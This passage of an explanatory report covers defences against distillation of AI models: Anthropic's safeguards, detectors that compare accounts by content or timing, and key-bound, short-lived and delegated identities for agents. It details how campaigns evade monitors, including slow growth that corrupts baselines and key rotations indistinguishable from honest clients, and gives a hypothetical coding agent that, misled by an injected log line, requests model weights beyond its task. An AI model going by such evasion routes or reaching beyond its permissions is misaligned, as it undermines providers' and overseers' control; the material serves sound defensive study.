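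Anthropic's published figures don't show how much each measure contributed to the 90 to 99%. The limits on output probably contributed much of it, because they apply to every affected account, while bans reach only the accounts Anthropic has identified, and their operators can open more. The classifier must have contributed too, since it blocks attempts directly. None of the measures depends on a baseline of an account's normal behaviour.

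The measured fall may also overstate the real one. Anthropic can only count data taken by distillers it has recognised, so the figure excludes any campaigns that have gone unnoticed. Some distillers may have moved to other models. Anthropic says that Zhipu's employees gave up on its Fable model because the safeguards were too strong, and switched to an older Claude model and another US company's leading model.

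### What honest developers pay

Many legitimate programs shorten or rearrange long conversations to save money. The limit on editing conversations forces some new customers to redesign such programs even if they already worked, while older customers can keep the same design. Account age is easy to check and doesn't require a behavioural baseline, but using it means treating every new customer as a possible distiller.

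A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would have little effect on a nightly job, which would lose one summary in a thousand. It matters more for an agent that makes 500 requests to finish one task. If false alarms occurred at random, about 39% of such tasks would run into at least one. In practice they probably cluster, so most customers would see none and a few would see many. A tutoring company whose product asks for long worked explanations might be among those few.

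Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has again charged for requests that its safeguards block, as long as the safeguard's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, to make repeated attempts expensive. Whether distillers or honest customers pay most of these charges depends on how common distillation is. A provider might handle a billion requests a day, 3 million of them from distillers, with a classifier that catches 90% of those and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest. It would block 2.7 million requests from distillers and about 1 million from honest customers. If the charges and other defences then drove away nine-tenths of the distillers' traffic, nearly 80% of the blocked and charged requests would come from honest customers, which would weaken the case for charging everyone.

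Charges for wrongly blocked requests average less than 0.1% of a customer's bill, which is usually trivial. A failed task that nobody notices until morning does more harm. A provider could refund customers whose blocked requests turn out to be harmless, but reviewers would have to read the content of blocked requests to find the harmless ones.

Identity checks burden some customers far more than others. In February, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because fraudsters exploited these routes most often. Students and new companies also have the least evidence to show a sceptical provider that they are legitimate. A legitimate company that sells an app built on Claude may resemble a relay, because thousands of unrelated people send requests through its account.

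According to 许, Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. The prospect of losing revenue gives other providers a reason to do less, since distillers pay like any other customers until someone investigates. A key stolen from an honest customer creates a similar conflict, because the provider bills for the thief's usage, although it may later have to cancel the bill.

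### Customers whose data the provider does not keep

Hospitals, law firms and banks often don't want an AI provider to store what they send. Under a zero-data-retention agreement, the provider doesn't keep the customer's requests or the model's replies. Microsoft lets customers with sensitive or legally regulated data apply to modify its abuse monitoring if they meet extra criteria and declare what they will use the service for.

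These customers have good reasons, but the same arrangement protects people who misuse it. In its September report, Anthropic lists abuse of zero data retention among the ways researchers linked to adversarial states got around its controls. It argues that safe access to its most advanced biology capabilities requires evidence about the customer and the institution, along with enough retained data to detect misuse. Anthropic also discovered that Moonshot was relaying customers' requests, some of which contained other companies' internal code and live passwords. Such content gives a provider a clue that the account holder didn't write the requests, but it is also the kind of material people don't want strangers to store.

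A provider that stores no content can still screen each request as it arrives. It can also record the time, network, model and number of tokens, which it needs for billing anyway. Those records would have been enough to notice the thefts from the tyre shop and the Mexican developers. The lack of stored content matters much more when the account itself is false, because the account's history is useless and the content of past requests is some of the best remaining evidence. A thief who steals a key from an exempt customer also gets the exemption.

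The provider could therefore ask for more proof of identity from customers who want it to store less of their data. A hospital can prove its identity once, when it signs the contract, and then send records that the provider doesn't store. Proving identity would be harder for a small clinic or a journalist working alone, who may have equally good reasons for secrecy but no institution to vouch for them.

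## Finding groups of accounts that act together

A false account may look like any small customer on its own, but thousands run by one operator may resemble each other more than unrelated customers would. A provider can therefore look for groups of unusually similar accounts, instead of checking whether each account differs from its own past behaviour.

Researchers who study fake reviews and social media manipulation have looked for groups of accounts that act together for years. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) lists earlier methods that look for accounts acting in lockstep or sharing contacts, content or timing. Its own method first establishes that something distorted overall traffic in a certain period, then works out which accounts took part.

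An AI provider would normally look first for shared payment cards, networks and devices. If the operator has hidden those links, the provider still has the requests and their arrival times.

### Monitors for a single account

The first defences against copying a model through its endpoint examined one account at a time. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) protected image classifiers, which label pictures, for example by type of road sign. Attackers at the time often made many slightly altered versions of a few real pictures. PRADA measured how far each new picture was from the most similar earlier one with the same label. An ordinary customer's distances roughly followed a bell curve, while an attacker's altered pictures produced spikes at a few values. Once an account had sent about 100 pictures, PRADA raised an alarm if the distances differed too much from a bell curve.

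On a model that reads handwritten digits, it caught two attacks within 140 queries and a slower one after 5,560, without any false alarms. On a model that reads road signs, a setting strict enough to catch every attack also raised many false alarms for simulated cars that photographed the same sign repeatedly as they approached it.

PRADA doesn't need a record of the customer's habits, but it assumes that theft leaves an unnatural pattern within one account. *D-ADD* (2025) found that PRADA barely reacted when attackers used natural pictures instead of altered ones. It also works poorly on text. In a later test, it flagged 52% of honest users and 49% of attackers. Juuti and colleagues acknowledged from the start that an attacker with enough accounts could avoid detection.

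### Testing a window of traffic

That later test comes from Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, who examine a window of traffic instead of an account. A window is a batch of 1,500 requests, which may come from one customer or from many. Software converts each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for requests with similar meanings. The detector then compares the window with a batch of past honest requests, using a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

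MMD² = average similarity within the window + average similarity within the honest batch − 2 × average similarity between the two

If both batches contain the same mix of topics, the three terms cancel. Suppose the similarity averages 0.3 between two honest requests, 0.6 between two attack requests and 0.1 between an honest request and an attack request. A window of only attack requests then gives 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.7. If attackers send only a tenth of the requests, the result is 0.007, because the measure shrinks with the square of their share.

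Liu and colleagues compared honest batches with each other 1,000 times and set the threshold at the value that only 5% of the comparisons exceeded. They tested the detector on 14 combinations of attack and honest requests. It flagged 0.3% of honest windows and every window in which attackers sent at least a quarter of the requests. Detection fell to 93.7% when attackers sent a tenth of the requests and to 59% when they sent a twentieth. It also depended heavily on window size. On five of the combinations, with attackers sending a twentieth of the requests, detection was 74% with 1,500 requests per window and 1% with 100.

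The false-alarm rate would probably be higher in practice, because the honest windows came from the same collections of text as the comparison batches, while real traffic changes from week to week. When another researcher ran an MMD test of this kind on real weekly traffic, with a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms, the actual rate was 11.6%. An alarm also applies to the whole window, so if the window covers many customers, the provider still has to find the accounts responsible.

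### Comparing accounts by what they ask

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) presents a detector that identifies suspicious accounts in three steps.

The first step gives each account a fingerprint of its topics. The software converts every request into an embedding and measures the embedding with several hundred probes. Each probe is a wave running through the space of possible embeddings. If an account keeps returning to one topic, its requests fall at similar points on the wave and add up, while requests on scattered topics largely cancel out. The detector then subtracts what the same number of ordinary requests from the previous four weeks would have produced:

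fingerprint = (account's total − n × ordinary average) / √n, rescaled by the ordinary variation

Here n is the number of requests the account sent. Because of the subtraction, an account doesn't look unusual just for asking about a topic that everybody is asking about that month.

In the second step, the detector compares the fingerprints of every pair of accounts and picks out the group whose fingerprints deviate most strongly together. Khilar's first version used the size of each deviation, so a single user who only asked about chemistry homework could dominate the result, and a campaign was harder to find if its accounts also sent ordinary requests. A later version, called hollowed selection, compares only the directions of the deviations. For example, if two accounts both deviate by 4 units towards mathematics, the product of their deviations is 16. If ordinary requests halve both deviations,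 the product drops to 4, but the directions stay the same apart from random noise.

The third step scores the group and compares its score with those from past weeks. The score is high if the group's requests concentrate on a broad topic but are not near-copies of each other, since honest groups often send near-copies. The threshold is the score that the top group exceeded in only 1% of past weeks.

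Khilar calculates this threshold from whole past weeks. The common shortcut of shuffling requests or accounts at random to see what scores arise by chance breaks up honest groups, such as a class of students with the same homework deadline. The detector would then raise an alarm at every deadline. Thresholds set once on early weeks led to false alarms in 12% of later tests instead of the intended 1%.

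### The benign-coordination barrier

Ordinary users coordinate too, whether they are students with a shared deadline or a company's scripts that send one template from several accounts. The detector will always find some group that stands out, so a campaign is visible only if it stands out more than the most coordinated group of ordinary users. Khilar calls this the benign-coordination barrier:

detection requires: campaign's score > the level that the top honest group exceeds in only 1% of weeks

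The detection threshold depends only on honest customers, so a provider can measure it before any attack. If the threshold is set at 3 because the highest-scoring honest group exceeds that score in one week out of a hundred, the detector will miss a campaign that scores 2.9, however much the campaign's accounts differ from a typical customer.

Some campaigns may be impossible to separate from honest groups. Suppose that in 20% of weeks an honest group appears whose requests follow the same pattern as the campaign's. A test that is allowed to raise false alarms in only 1% of weeks can detect the campaign in at most 0.01 / 0.20, or 5%, of weeks. To detect it more often, the provider would also have to flag the honest group more often.

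If the campaign differs even slightly from honest groups, the provider can accumulate evidence over time. With a false-alarm rate of α, the best possible test needs on average about this long:

weeks needed ≈ ln(1/α) / D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the weekly scores with and without the campaign, the measure used earlier for how informative a client's address is. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, ln(1/α) is 4.6, so detection takes about nine weeks if D is 0.5. If the operator halves D by making the campaign less distinctive, detection takes about eighteen weeks. The Alibaba campaign that Anthropic reported ran from May to July, so a nine-week delay would have let about two-thirds of it through.

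The barrier also changes over time. Khilar measured how strongly ordinary users moved together compared with randomly shuffled data. The ratio was 1.14 in one period of the same public log and 2.22 in a later one, so a provider would have to keep measuring this ratio.

### Results on 17 untouched weeks

The log was WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Khilar treated each anonymised internet address as an account and developed the method on about a million requests. Khilar then ran the finished detectors once on data from 17 later weeks, which were not used in the design. Each simulated campaign had 50 accounts that together sent about 1,640 requests a week, or about 33 per account, which matched the volume of ordinary users.

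The table gives the share of weekly tests that raised an alarm. Like hollowed selection, the third detector compares directions, but it scores up to 20 candidate groups instead of one.

| Activity | First version | Hollowed selection | Several groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic only (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Campaign that sends questions from a maths data set | 86% | 100% | 97% |
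| Same campaign, half of it ordinary questions | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Campaign made up of real users' questions | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Honest evaluation run from ten accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |

Monitors that examined one account at a time caught at most 1% of the simple maths campaigns in the development weeks, because no single account did anything odd. Comparing accounts clearly helps here. But the false-alarm rates are rough, because all the false alarms came from two or three of the 17 weeks.

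When the first version raised an alarm in the development weeks, nearly all the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but they made up only 12% to 31% of the campaign's 50 accounts. A provider that banned them would leave most of the campaign's accounts running.

In one experiment, campaigns that escaped detection also collected less useful training data. Khilar trained a small model on the questions and answers that each campaign would have collected. The easily detected campaign raised the model's score on a maths test by 10.4 percentage points, and the best undetected one raised it by 4.4 points. Liu and colleagues found a similar loss when attackers chose requests that resembled honest traffic, with the copied model's accuracy falling from 76% to 67%. But in Khilar's tests, models that already had some skill in maths learned the answer format from a hundred examples, and campaigns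 disguised with ordinary questions worked just as well. A developer that already has a capable model may therefore lose little by hiding its campaign.

### Honest evaluations that look like theft

The last row of the table shows the most serious problem for honest customers. A company choosing between AI models may run the same test questions through each one, using several accounts to save time. In the development weeks, honest groups running a maths test from three or ten accounts triggered the first version in 79% to 80% of weeks, about as often as the campaigns did.

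The detector caught campaigns more often when humans, rather than machines, had written the training questions, although Khilar had expected it to recognise typical features of machine-written ones. It responds to any group of accounts whose questions shift together towards a topic the rest of the traffic rarely covers. A distiller and a prospective customer may send the same questions but use the answers differently.

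### A few accounts among thousands

The simulated campaigns made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each test. A campaign of 50 accounts among 100,000 customers would make up 0.05%. When Khilar reduced the campaign's share to 2.5% or less, no version achieved useful detection with an acceptable false-alarm rate.

The first version failed because it picked the wrong accounts. Even when the campaign made up only 0.5% of 10,000 accounts, its group scored above the threshold if Khilar identified the group for the software. This suggests that outside information about which accounts belong to a campaign could help a great deal. Given 30% of the campaign's accounts, the software added the 50 most similar ones and found 96% to 100% of the whole campaign. Those figures are optimistic, because Khilar knew the campaign's size and chose the thresholds with hindsight.

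Real campaigns can be scattered even more thinly. Anthropic says the networks of false accounts that resell access to Claude spread their traffic across its own interface and other companies' cloud platforms. Anthropic's logs might therefore contain only part of a group.

Any detector that uses only the requests may be unable to identify relays, because the questions they forward come from real people. Relays might still be detectable, for example if one account mixes many people's conversations. Khilar did not simulate relays, so these experiments don't show whether such a detector would find the one that sent Moonshot's customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts.

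Also, WildChat contains consumer conversations, whereas much of an endpoint's traffic comes from programs. Companies' programs share templates, schedules and test sets, so an endpoint's honest customers are probably more coordinated than the people in WildChat, and that would raise the barrier.

### Slow growth that corrupts the baseline

Comparing groups doesn't rely on a false account's own history, but the provider still needs a record of normal traffic. If a campaign starts small and grows over several weeks, its early activity becomes part of that record.

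In the 17 untouched weeks, gradual growth cut hollowed selection's detection rate from 98% to 32%. The rate for the detector that scores several groups fell from 89% to zero. A longer record doesn't solve the problem, because the threshold depends on the top 1% of past scores. If the record contains 1,000 scores, eleven high ones from the campaign are enough to set the threshold.

Liu and colleagues found that contamination can also cause false alarms. When they replaced 5% of the honest reference requests with attack requests, the share of clean windows flagged rose from 1% to 63%. With 10% contamination, that share reached 94%, and the detector missed every window in which attackers sent a tenth of the requests. Those windows matched the contaminated reference data, while clean windows differed from it.

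A provider can keep a frozen copy of the record from before the campaign. In one of Khilar's development tests, this raised detection of a slowly growing campaign from 12% to 44%, but the false-alarm rate was 5.2% because honest customers' behaviour had changed. Khilar therefore recommends keeping both a frozen record and an updated one, and checking how far the thresholds drift.

The provider can also run an experiment that doesn't depend on old records. It slows a suspicious group of accounts in randomly chosen weeks and checks whether other accounts take over the work. In simulations, this exposed every campaign that moved its work to accounts outside the slowed group. But the test also flagged an honest team with backup accounts in 82% to 98% of runs, and each test took twelve weeks.

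*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that doesn't require the provider to find the group. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a distiller who asks similar questions from many accounts normally receives independent answers. The method links these random choices across accounts, so that pooling the answers yields less new information, while each customer still receives answers with the usual probabilities. In experiments with images and text, this weakened the copied models without affecting ordinary users' outputs. Like the limits on output described earlier, the method applies to every account.

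### Accounts that take turns

The timing of requests can link accounts even if the content of the questions does not. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) uses only the times when each request arrived and its answer ended. An extraction campaign typically runs several workers, programs that send a request and wait for the full answer before sending the next one. Another program, the dispatcher, assigns each request an API key from one of the accounts.

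Suppose eight workers share forty keys, and the dispatcher picks a key at random for each request. The workers spend 80% of their time waiting for answers, so on average 6.4 requests are in progress, and never more than eight. When a request on one key finishes, the worker soon starts another, usually on a different key, so activity moves from key to key.

Forty unrelated customers have no such limit. Sometimes many of them are active at once, and sometimes hardly any. The occupancy ratio measures the difference:

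R = variance of the total number of requests in progress / sum of the variances for the individual keys

For the eight workers, the variance of the total is 8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.28. Each key has a variance of about 0.157, and the variances of all forty keys sum to 6.27, so R is 1.28 / 6.27, or about 0.2. If the keys belonged to unrelated customers, the variance of the total would equal that sum and R would be 1. The total has a standard deviation of 1.1 requests for the shared workers, compared with 2.5 for unrelated customers whose keys are equally variable.

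A dispatcher that goes through a list of keys in order gives every account almost the same number of requests, and neighbouring keys on the list tend to be busy at overlapping times. Adding random delays of up to 30 seconds did not hide this pattern.

### From a few known accounts to the rest

Khilar recommends using timing mainly to find more of a campaign's accounts after another method has identified some. Suppose a classifier that reads requests, or a shared payment card, has identified a fifth of them. The software then ranks all other accounts by how well their timing fits that of the known ones. It checks whether an account is busy when the known ones are idle, whether its requests start just after theirs end, and whether it is active at the same moments. To choose among these three signals, it hides each known account in turn, then selects the signal that ranks the hidden accounts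 highest.

Within 20 minutes, this method achieved an AUC of 0.92 to 1.00 for four common types of dispatcher. The tests used both 742 keys on a small live system and simulated campaigns added to real traffic from Chutes, a public service that runs AI models. The Chutes recordings covered three separate hours, with 1,611 to 3,069 active accounts in each. Since Anthropic has banned some distillation accounts within two hours, 20 minutes is fast enough to be useful.

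A ranking with a high AUC can still put many innocent accounts on the shortlist. At an AUC of 0.97, a campaign account ranks, on average, below 3% of the unrelated accounts, or 90 out of 3,000. In one test with 703 keys and an AUC of 0.97, Khilar shortlisted as many top-ranked keys as the campaign had, and 28% of them were not part of the campaign.

The method's performance also depends on how the dispatcher switches keys. Campaigns that used each key until it reached its limit or a timer ran out scored between 0.64 and 0.81. For a pool of AI agents that each kept one key for a whole task, the ranking was no better than chance, because the agents switched keys too rarely to leave a pattern.

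Searching without any known accounts was much less effective. In all three hours of Chutes traffic, the software failed to find a simulated campaign that rotated through its keys. It did find real accounts that behaved this way. In one hour, 46 accounts each completed between 183 and 191 requests, almost all to the same model. If a dispatcher had chosen accounts at random, the numbers would have varied far more. Nobody outside the service knows who runs these accounts, and their owner may be doing nothing wrong.

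### A company that spreads work over its own keys

In one live test, Khilar included a legitimate company whose four workers shared ten keys. Its occupancy ratio was 0.097, compared with 0.096 for a campaign with the same kind of dispatcher, and the software classified the two identically. It also ranked the company's remaining keys perfectly (AUC 1.00), so a false alarm about one key could lead a provider to all the others.

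Honest teams of agents may look the same as a campaign. If a lead agent starts forty copies of itself and they draw keys from a common pool, they will rotate through the keys for the same reason a campaign does. Timing can show that accounts share machinery, but not what the machinery is for. If honest groups outnumber campaigns ten to one, ten of every eleven groups found by a perfect detector of shared machinery would be honest. The Chutes recordings contained about one rotating group per hour among a few thousand accounts, which suggests that such groups are not rare.

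Khilar proves that certain arrangements of workers and keys produce exactly the same timestamps as unrelated honest clients, so no timing test can detect a campaign that uses them. Hiding this way barely slowed a campaign when each key had a generous request limit. When the limits were tight and the operator could run only a few workers at once, the campaign kept just 55% to 61% of its speed. Tighter limits would therefore slow hidden campaigns more, but they would also slow down honest customers with busy programs.

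All the campaigns in these timing experiments were artificial, and most of the live tests used one small model on a single chip. The results on Chutes traffic are more convincing, although three hours of traffic is too short to show a daily or weekly cycle.

A provider can prevent some of the confusion by having each company register all its keys under one organisation. The provider then knows that those keys belong together, so shared timing among them is no reason for suspicion. A person would still need to review resellers and teams that share accounts across several organisations.

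## Identity and permissions that do not depend on habit

If a company registers all its keys under one name, its provider no longer has to guess from their timing that they belong together. A service can likewise require a program to prove its identity for a single request, then check whether someone with authority has allowed the action. Neither check needs a behavioural baseline, so both work on a client's first request.

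API keys and ordinary tokens fail the first check because anyone can use a copy. Alnour and colleagues describe a 2023 breach of the customer support system at Okta, which manages logins for other businesses. The attackers found session tokens in files that customers had uploaded and used them to take over sessions those customers had already authenticated. Anthropic describes intruders who went from one stolen developer token to full administrative control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

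### Tokens that need a private key

A program can generate a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key, which it can share. Others can use the public key to check a signature made with the private key, but can't feasibly derive the private key from the public one. A key-bound token contains a fingerprint of the public key. The service accepts the token only from a client that proves it has the private key.

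RFC 8705, an internet standard from 2020, puts this proof into the encrypted connection. Websites already prove their identity to visitors through a protocol called TLS, and in mutual TLS the client does so too:

1. The client connects to the authorisation server, presents a certificate with its public key, and signs part of the opening exchange with its private key.
2. The authorisation server issues an access token that contains the certificate's fingerprint.
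3. The client connects to the service in the same way and sends the token.
4. The service compares the fingerprint in the token with the certificate on the connection, and refuses the request if they differ.

At many companies, a load balancer ends the encrypted connection and distributes requests among servers. Those servers cannot check the client's proof unless the load balancer forwards the certificate's details. RFC 9449 (2023), known as DPoP, avoids this problem by attaching a proof to each request. The client signs a short statement containing the request's type and address, the time, a random identifier and a fingerprint of the token. The service checks the signature, the key and whether the statement matches the request.

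Someone who finds a DPoP token in a log can't sign new statements. If they also intercept a signed statement, they can only send requests of the same type to the same address for a short time, and the service can prevent this by rejecting identifiers it has already seen. But the signature doesn't cover the body of the request, so an interceptor whose request arrives before the original could still replace the prompt.

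NIST says DPoP can prevent many kinds of token theft for both people and programs. It helps much less if the private key is stored in an ordinary file beside the token, because a thief can copy both. A security chip can sign statements without releasing the key, so a thief has to keep working through the client's own machine.

*AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agents, describes another arrangement in which the agent never holds the real credential. A vault keeps it and gives the agent a handle, a reference that other services cannot use. This protects the credential, but the vault still has to check who presents the handle.

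### Identities that last an hour

Before issuing a key-bound token to the shop's nightly job, the authorisation server has to know that the public key belongs to the job. Engineers often solve this by leaving a permanent secret on the job's server, which a thief can copy. SPIFFE, a framework for giving identities to running programs, removes the need for that secret. Its companion software, SPIRE, works roughly like this:

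1. An engineer writes a rule that gives a name, such as "email-summaries", to a certain program on certain machines.
2. A helper on each machine proves to a central server which machine it is on, for example with a document signed by the cloud provider.
3. When the program asks for an identity, the helper asks the operating system which program is asking, and compares the answer with the rules.
4. If a rule matches, the program receives a private key and a certificate with its name, valid for an hour by default.
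5. The helper supplies a new certificate before the old one expires.

A thief who copies both the certificate and its key can use them for at most an hour, whereas the AI key that Anthropic's intruders stole worked for roughly three weeks. An automated attacker can still do serious damage in an hour, especially if the first theft leads to credentials that last longer. SPIFFE also offers a bearer token that needs no private key. SPIRE limits this token to five minutes by default.

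This design suits the lead agent that starts forty short-lived copies of itself, because each copy can get a credential when it starts. But all forty run the same program, so they normally match the same rule and receive the same name. If the company wants to know which copy made a request, it has to add an identifier for each one.

### Evidence of what is running

SPIRE's helper relies on the operating system to report which program is asking. An intruder who controls the operating system can falsify the report. Attestation, cryptographic evidence of which software is running on which machine, makes this harder:

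1. As the machine starts, each piece of software calculates a fingerprint of the next piece before running it, and a security chip records the fingerprints.
2. The service sends the machine a random number, so that an old answer won't work.
3. The chip signs the number and the fingerprints with a key that never leaves it.
4. The service checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved software.
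5. If everything matches, the service releases a token or a decryption key.

A weight store could keep its files encrypted and release the decryption key only to machines that run approved serving software. A thief could not then use a stolen employee password to decrypt the files on their own computer. When the company upgrades the software, an engineer adds the new version's fingerprint to the approved list, whereas a behavioural baseline might need two weeks to adjust. If the engineer forgets, the store refuses the key to every upgraded machine.

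Attestation can't show that approved software is free of flaws, and an intruder who exploits one after the machine has started may leave every recorded fingerprint unchanged. Agents add a further difficulty because the same program and model can behave very differently after reading different text. Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) proposes tying an agent's short-lived identity to signatures of its code and model, and checking them at every critical operation. This would reveal a substituted model, but not one that has received bad instructions. If a customer's agent uses a model on a provider's servers, attestation of the customer's machine can cover only the software around the model.

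### One coding agent, from approval to refusal

These mechanisms identify the program but not the person it works for or its task. OAuth alone doesn't supply that information. *AI Identity* points out that OAuth assumes a person consents in real time and access is delegated only once, from one client to one server. Developers who use OAuth unchanged for agents tend to let the agent reuse a person's token or give it a broad API key.

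*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding two tokens to the one that already identifies a person after login. An agent-ID token describes the agent, including what it can't do. A delegation token, which the person signs, refers to the other two and lists the agent's permissions and when they end.

Suppose an engineer at an AI company wants a coding agent to find out why a safety test gives different scores on two machines. The engineer logs in with a hardware key and approves this delegation:

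| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Person | The engineer |
| Agent | Coding agent, copy 17 |
| Task | Find out why the test scores differ |
| Resources | Test code (read and change), test logs (read), inference endpoint |
| Limit | 500 requests to the model |
| Expiry | 6 p.m., two hours after approval |
| Key | Fingerprint of the agent's public key |

The fingerprint makes this a key-bound token as well. The company's system could then handle the agent's work as follows:

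1. The agent's machine passes attestation, and the agent receives its short-lived identity.
2. The agent sends the test code to the inference endpoint with the delegation token and a fresh signature.
3. The endpoint checks the signature, the expiry time and the remaining allowance. It returns the model's reply and reduces the allowance to 499.
4. The agent reads a log that contains the line "copy the checkpoint and compare the files directly", and requests the weight file.
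5. The weight store confirms the identities of the agent and the engineer. It refuses anyway, because weight files are not among the task's resources, and records the attempt.

The engineer may have permission to read that checkpoint and may do so every week. If the agent had simply used the engineer's login, a behavioural baseline would have seen an ordinary read. A strict delegation check allows an action only if it falls into all three of these sets:

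allowed actions = what the person may do ∩ what the agent may do ∩ what the task permits

∩ means the overlap. If the agent needs the checkpoint, the engineer can approve another task, preferably one that runs the comparison where the weights are stored and returns only the scores.

The agent may also start a helper to read the logs. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of a common login standard, says that no delegator may grant more permissions than it holds. The helper could get read access to the logs and 50 of the remaining model requests, for instance, but no access to the weights. The service has to check the whole chain of delegation, but according to *AI Identity*, no production-ready standard yet lets every server along a chain of several agents trace the authority back to the original person.

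### What the thief still gets

The table compares the designs, and its entries are judgements. The last column covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads, as somebody may have done in the log.

| Design | Thief copies only the token or certificate | Thief controls the client's machine | Hostile text misleads the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static API key | Full use of the key until someone cancels it | The same | Full use of the key |
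| Key-bound token | No use without the private key | Full use of the token, and perhaps a copy of the private key | Full use of the token |
| Short-lived workload identity | No use without the private key | New credentials for as long as the break-in lasts | Full use of the identity's permissions |
| Attested workload | No use without the private key | Full use if the break-in leaves the fingerprints unchanged | Full use of the workload's permissions |
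| Key-bound delegation | No use without the private key | Use of each task the person approves, until it expires | Use of the current task's permissions |

Key-bound tokens largely solve the problem of keys that leak through logs and configuration files. They offer little protection against a compromised machine, and none against an agent that sends hostile requests with its own valid signature. Limits on the task help in both cases, but only if they are tight. If the engineer had approved "all company storage" to avoid interruptions, the weight store would have checked every signature correctly and still released the file.

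### How far the proposals have got

The basic parts are the most mature. Mutual TLS already protects bank customers' data in Britain's and Brazil's open banking systems, and companies run SPIFFE in their data centres. Anthropic's API accepts workload identities as well as static keys. Booth and colleagues note that the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to tools, mainly uses OAuth to authorise agents. But an agent can use the protocol without a token that names its task.

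South and colleagues' three-token framework is a research proposal. In October 2025, the OpenID Foundation, which maintains the login standard the framework extends, published a broader paper. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) sets out the resources that already exist and treats agents' own identities and delegated authority as longer-term problems. In its reply to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) described the infrastructure for managing identity and access as "still maturing in its use and deployment".

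During 2026, NIST moved from asking questions towards issuing guidance. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST's February concept paper, by Booth and colleagues, drew more than 600 formal responses. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from theft and misuse. They cover how services issue, verify and revoke tokens, including those for APIs, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026). NIST's blog series on agents continued in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). But the demonstration project was still at the planning stage in November. Booth and colleagues intend it to produce a practice guide with a working example built from commercial products.

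That project will initially cover only agents inside an organisation. It could therefore help an AI company control its own agents working near the model weights much sooner than it helps an endpoint provider identify customers' agents. NIST also considers consumers' agents harder to handle, because a service has little control over their identities and may mistake an agent for its user.

Governments and vendors are also at an early stage. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) quotes Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, saying that the government has no unified system across agencies for establishing AI agents' identities. Jadhav's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (2026) reports that Nvidia announced a platform in September that controls what agents may access as they run, with optional hardware monitoring.

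AI developers also run trusted-access programmes, which give vetted customers capabilities that others can't use. In OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, introduced in February 2026, security professionals verify their identity. Anthropic wants similar vetting for its most advanced biology capabilities. These programmes let a provider relax safeguards for a hospital or a security firm without relaxing them for everyone.

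A thief who steals a vetted customer's key also gets that customer's weaker safeguards, just as they would get its exemption from data retention. The contractors who used Anthropic's models beyond their assigned work also belonged to companies that Anthropic had chosen to trust. Deciding that a customer deserves access doesn't establish who is using that access today. A provider that vets customers carefully but then gives them a static API key has left out the check on who is using the key, which costs less than the vetting.

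### Comparing behaviour with the task

Monitoring is still useful when an agent stays within its permissions, but the service can compare the agent's actions with its declared task instead of its past actions. The engineer's agent has no reason to use most of its model requests on chemistry questions, or to read every file in the test repository twice. An analyst can judge this from the task description even if the agent has existed for only ten minutes.

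Firm limits also cap the loss when monitoring fails. If an intruder takes over the agent's machine after 30 minutes, and the agent has already used 120 requests, the intruder can send at most 380 more before 6 p.m. In the earlier example of a coding agent with irregular habits, a thief could add 2,700 requests on an average day without crossing the baseline's threshold. The intruder can't use the agent's key to raise the limit, because only the engineer's login can approve an increase.

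Refused requests are another signal that doesn't require a behavioural history. Most will be innocent, since agents try unexpected routes to a goal. If a company runs 5,000 agent tasks a day and 2% of them attempt something outside their permissions, 100 tasks will have refused requests. The company doesn't need to investigate them all, because the service has already blocked the actions. If only two of the 100 tried to open weight files, an analyst can quickly read those two transcripts.

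### Tasks that nobody can describe in advance

The most serious practical objection is that people give agents open-ended work because they don't know what it will involve. Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can grant an agent only the permissions it needs when its actions aren't fully predictable. South and colleagues acknowledge that formal permission languages handle open-ended tasks poorly and that their rules can become very long.

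An agent's permissions can restrict resources rather than actions. An engineer can't list the commands the agent will run, but can list the folders it may change and the services it may contact. Ordinary software can enforce that list even when hostile text has fooled the model. A plain-language instruction such as "don't touch anything sensitive" offers no such guarantee, because the agent has to interpret it.

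A model can draft the rules so that people don't have to write them themselves. In South and colleagues' example, a user allows access to one project's folders but not to its financial folders. The model turns this into a formal policy, which the user corrects and approves. But users may miss mistakes in a long policy, and an attacker could try to manipulate the model that writes it. The paper leaves it to later research to test how reliably models draft these policies.

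An agent can also ask for more access partway through a task. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth, let it ask for access as specific as one file for ten minutes. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" for an agent's actions, which could reduce interruptions and therefore the temptation to approve requests without reading them.

This objection matters less for model weights than for inference endpoints. Hardly any coding task requires a copy of a model's weights, so a company can exclude the weight store from almost every delegation without knowing what else the agent will do. At an inference endpoint, a distiller can declare "general research" and send queries that fit that description. Declared tasks help the endpoint's provider limit the damage from a stolen credential, but they won't expose a customer who lied from the start.

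### Privacy and small developers

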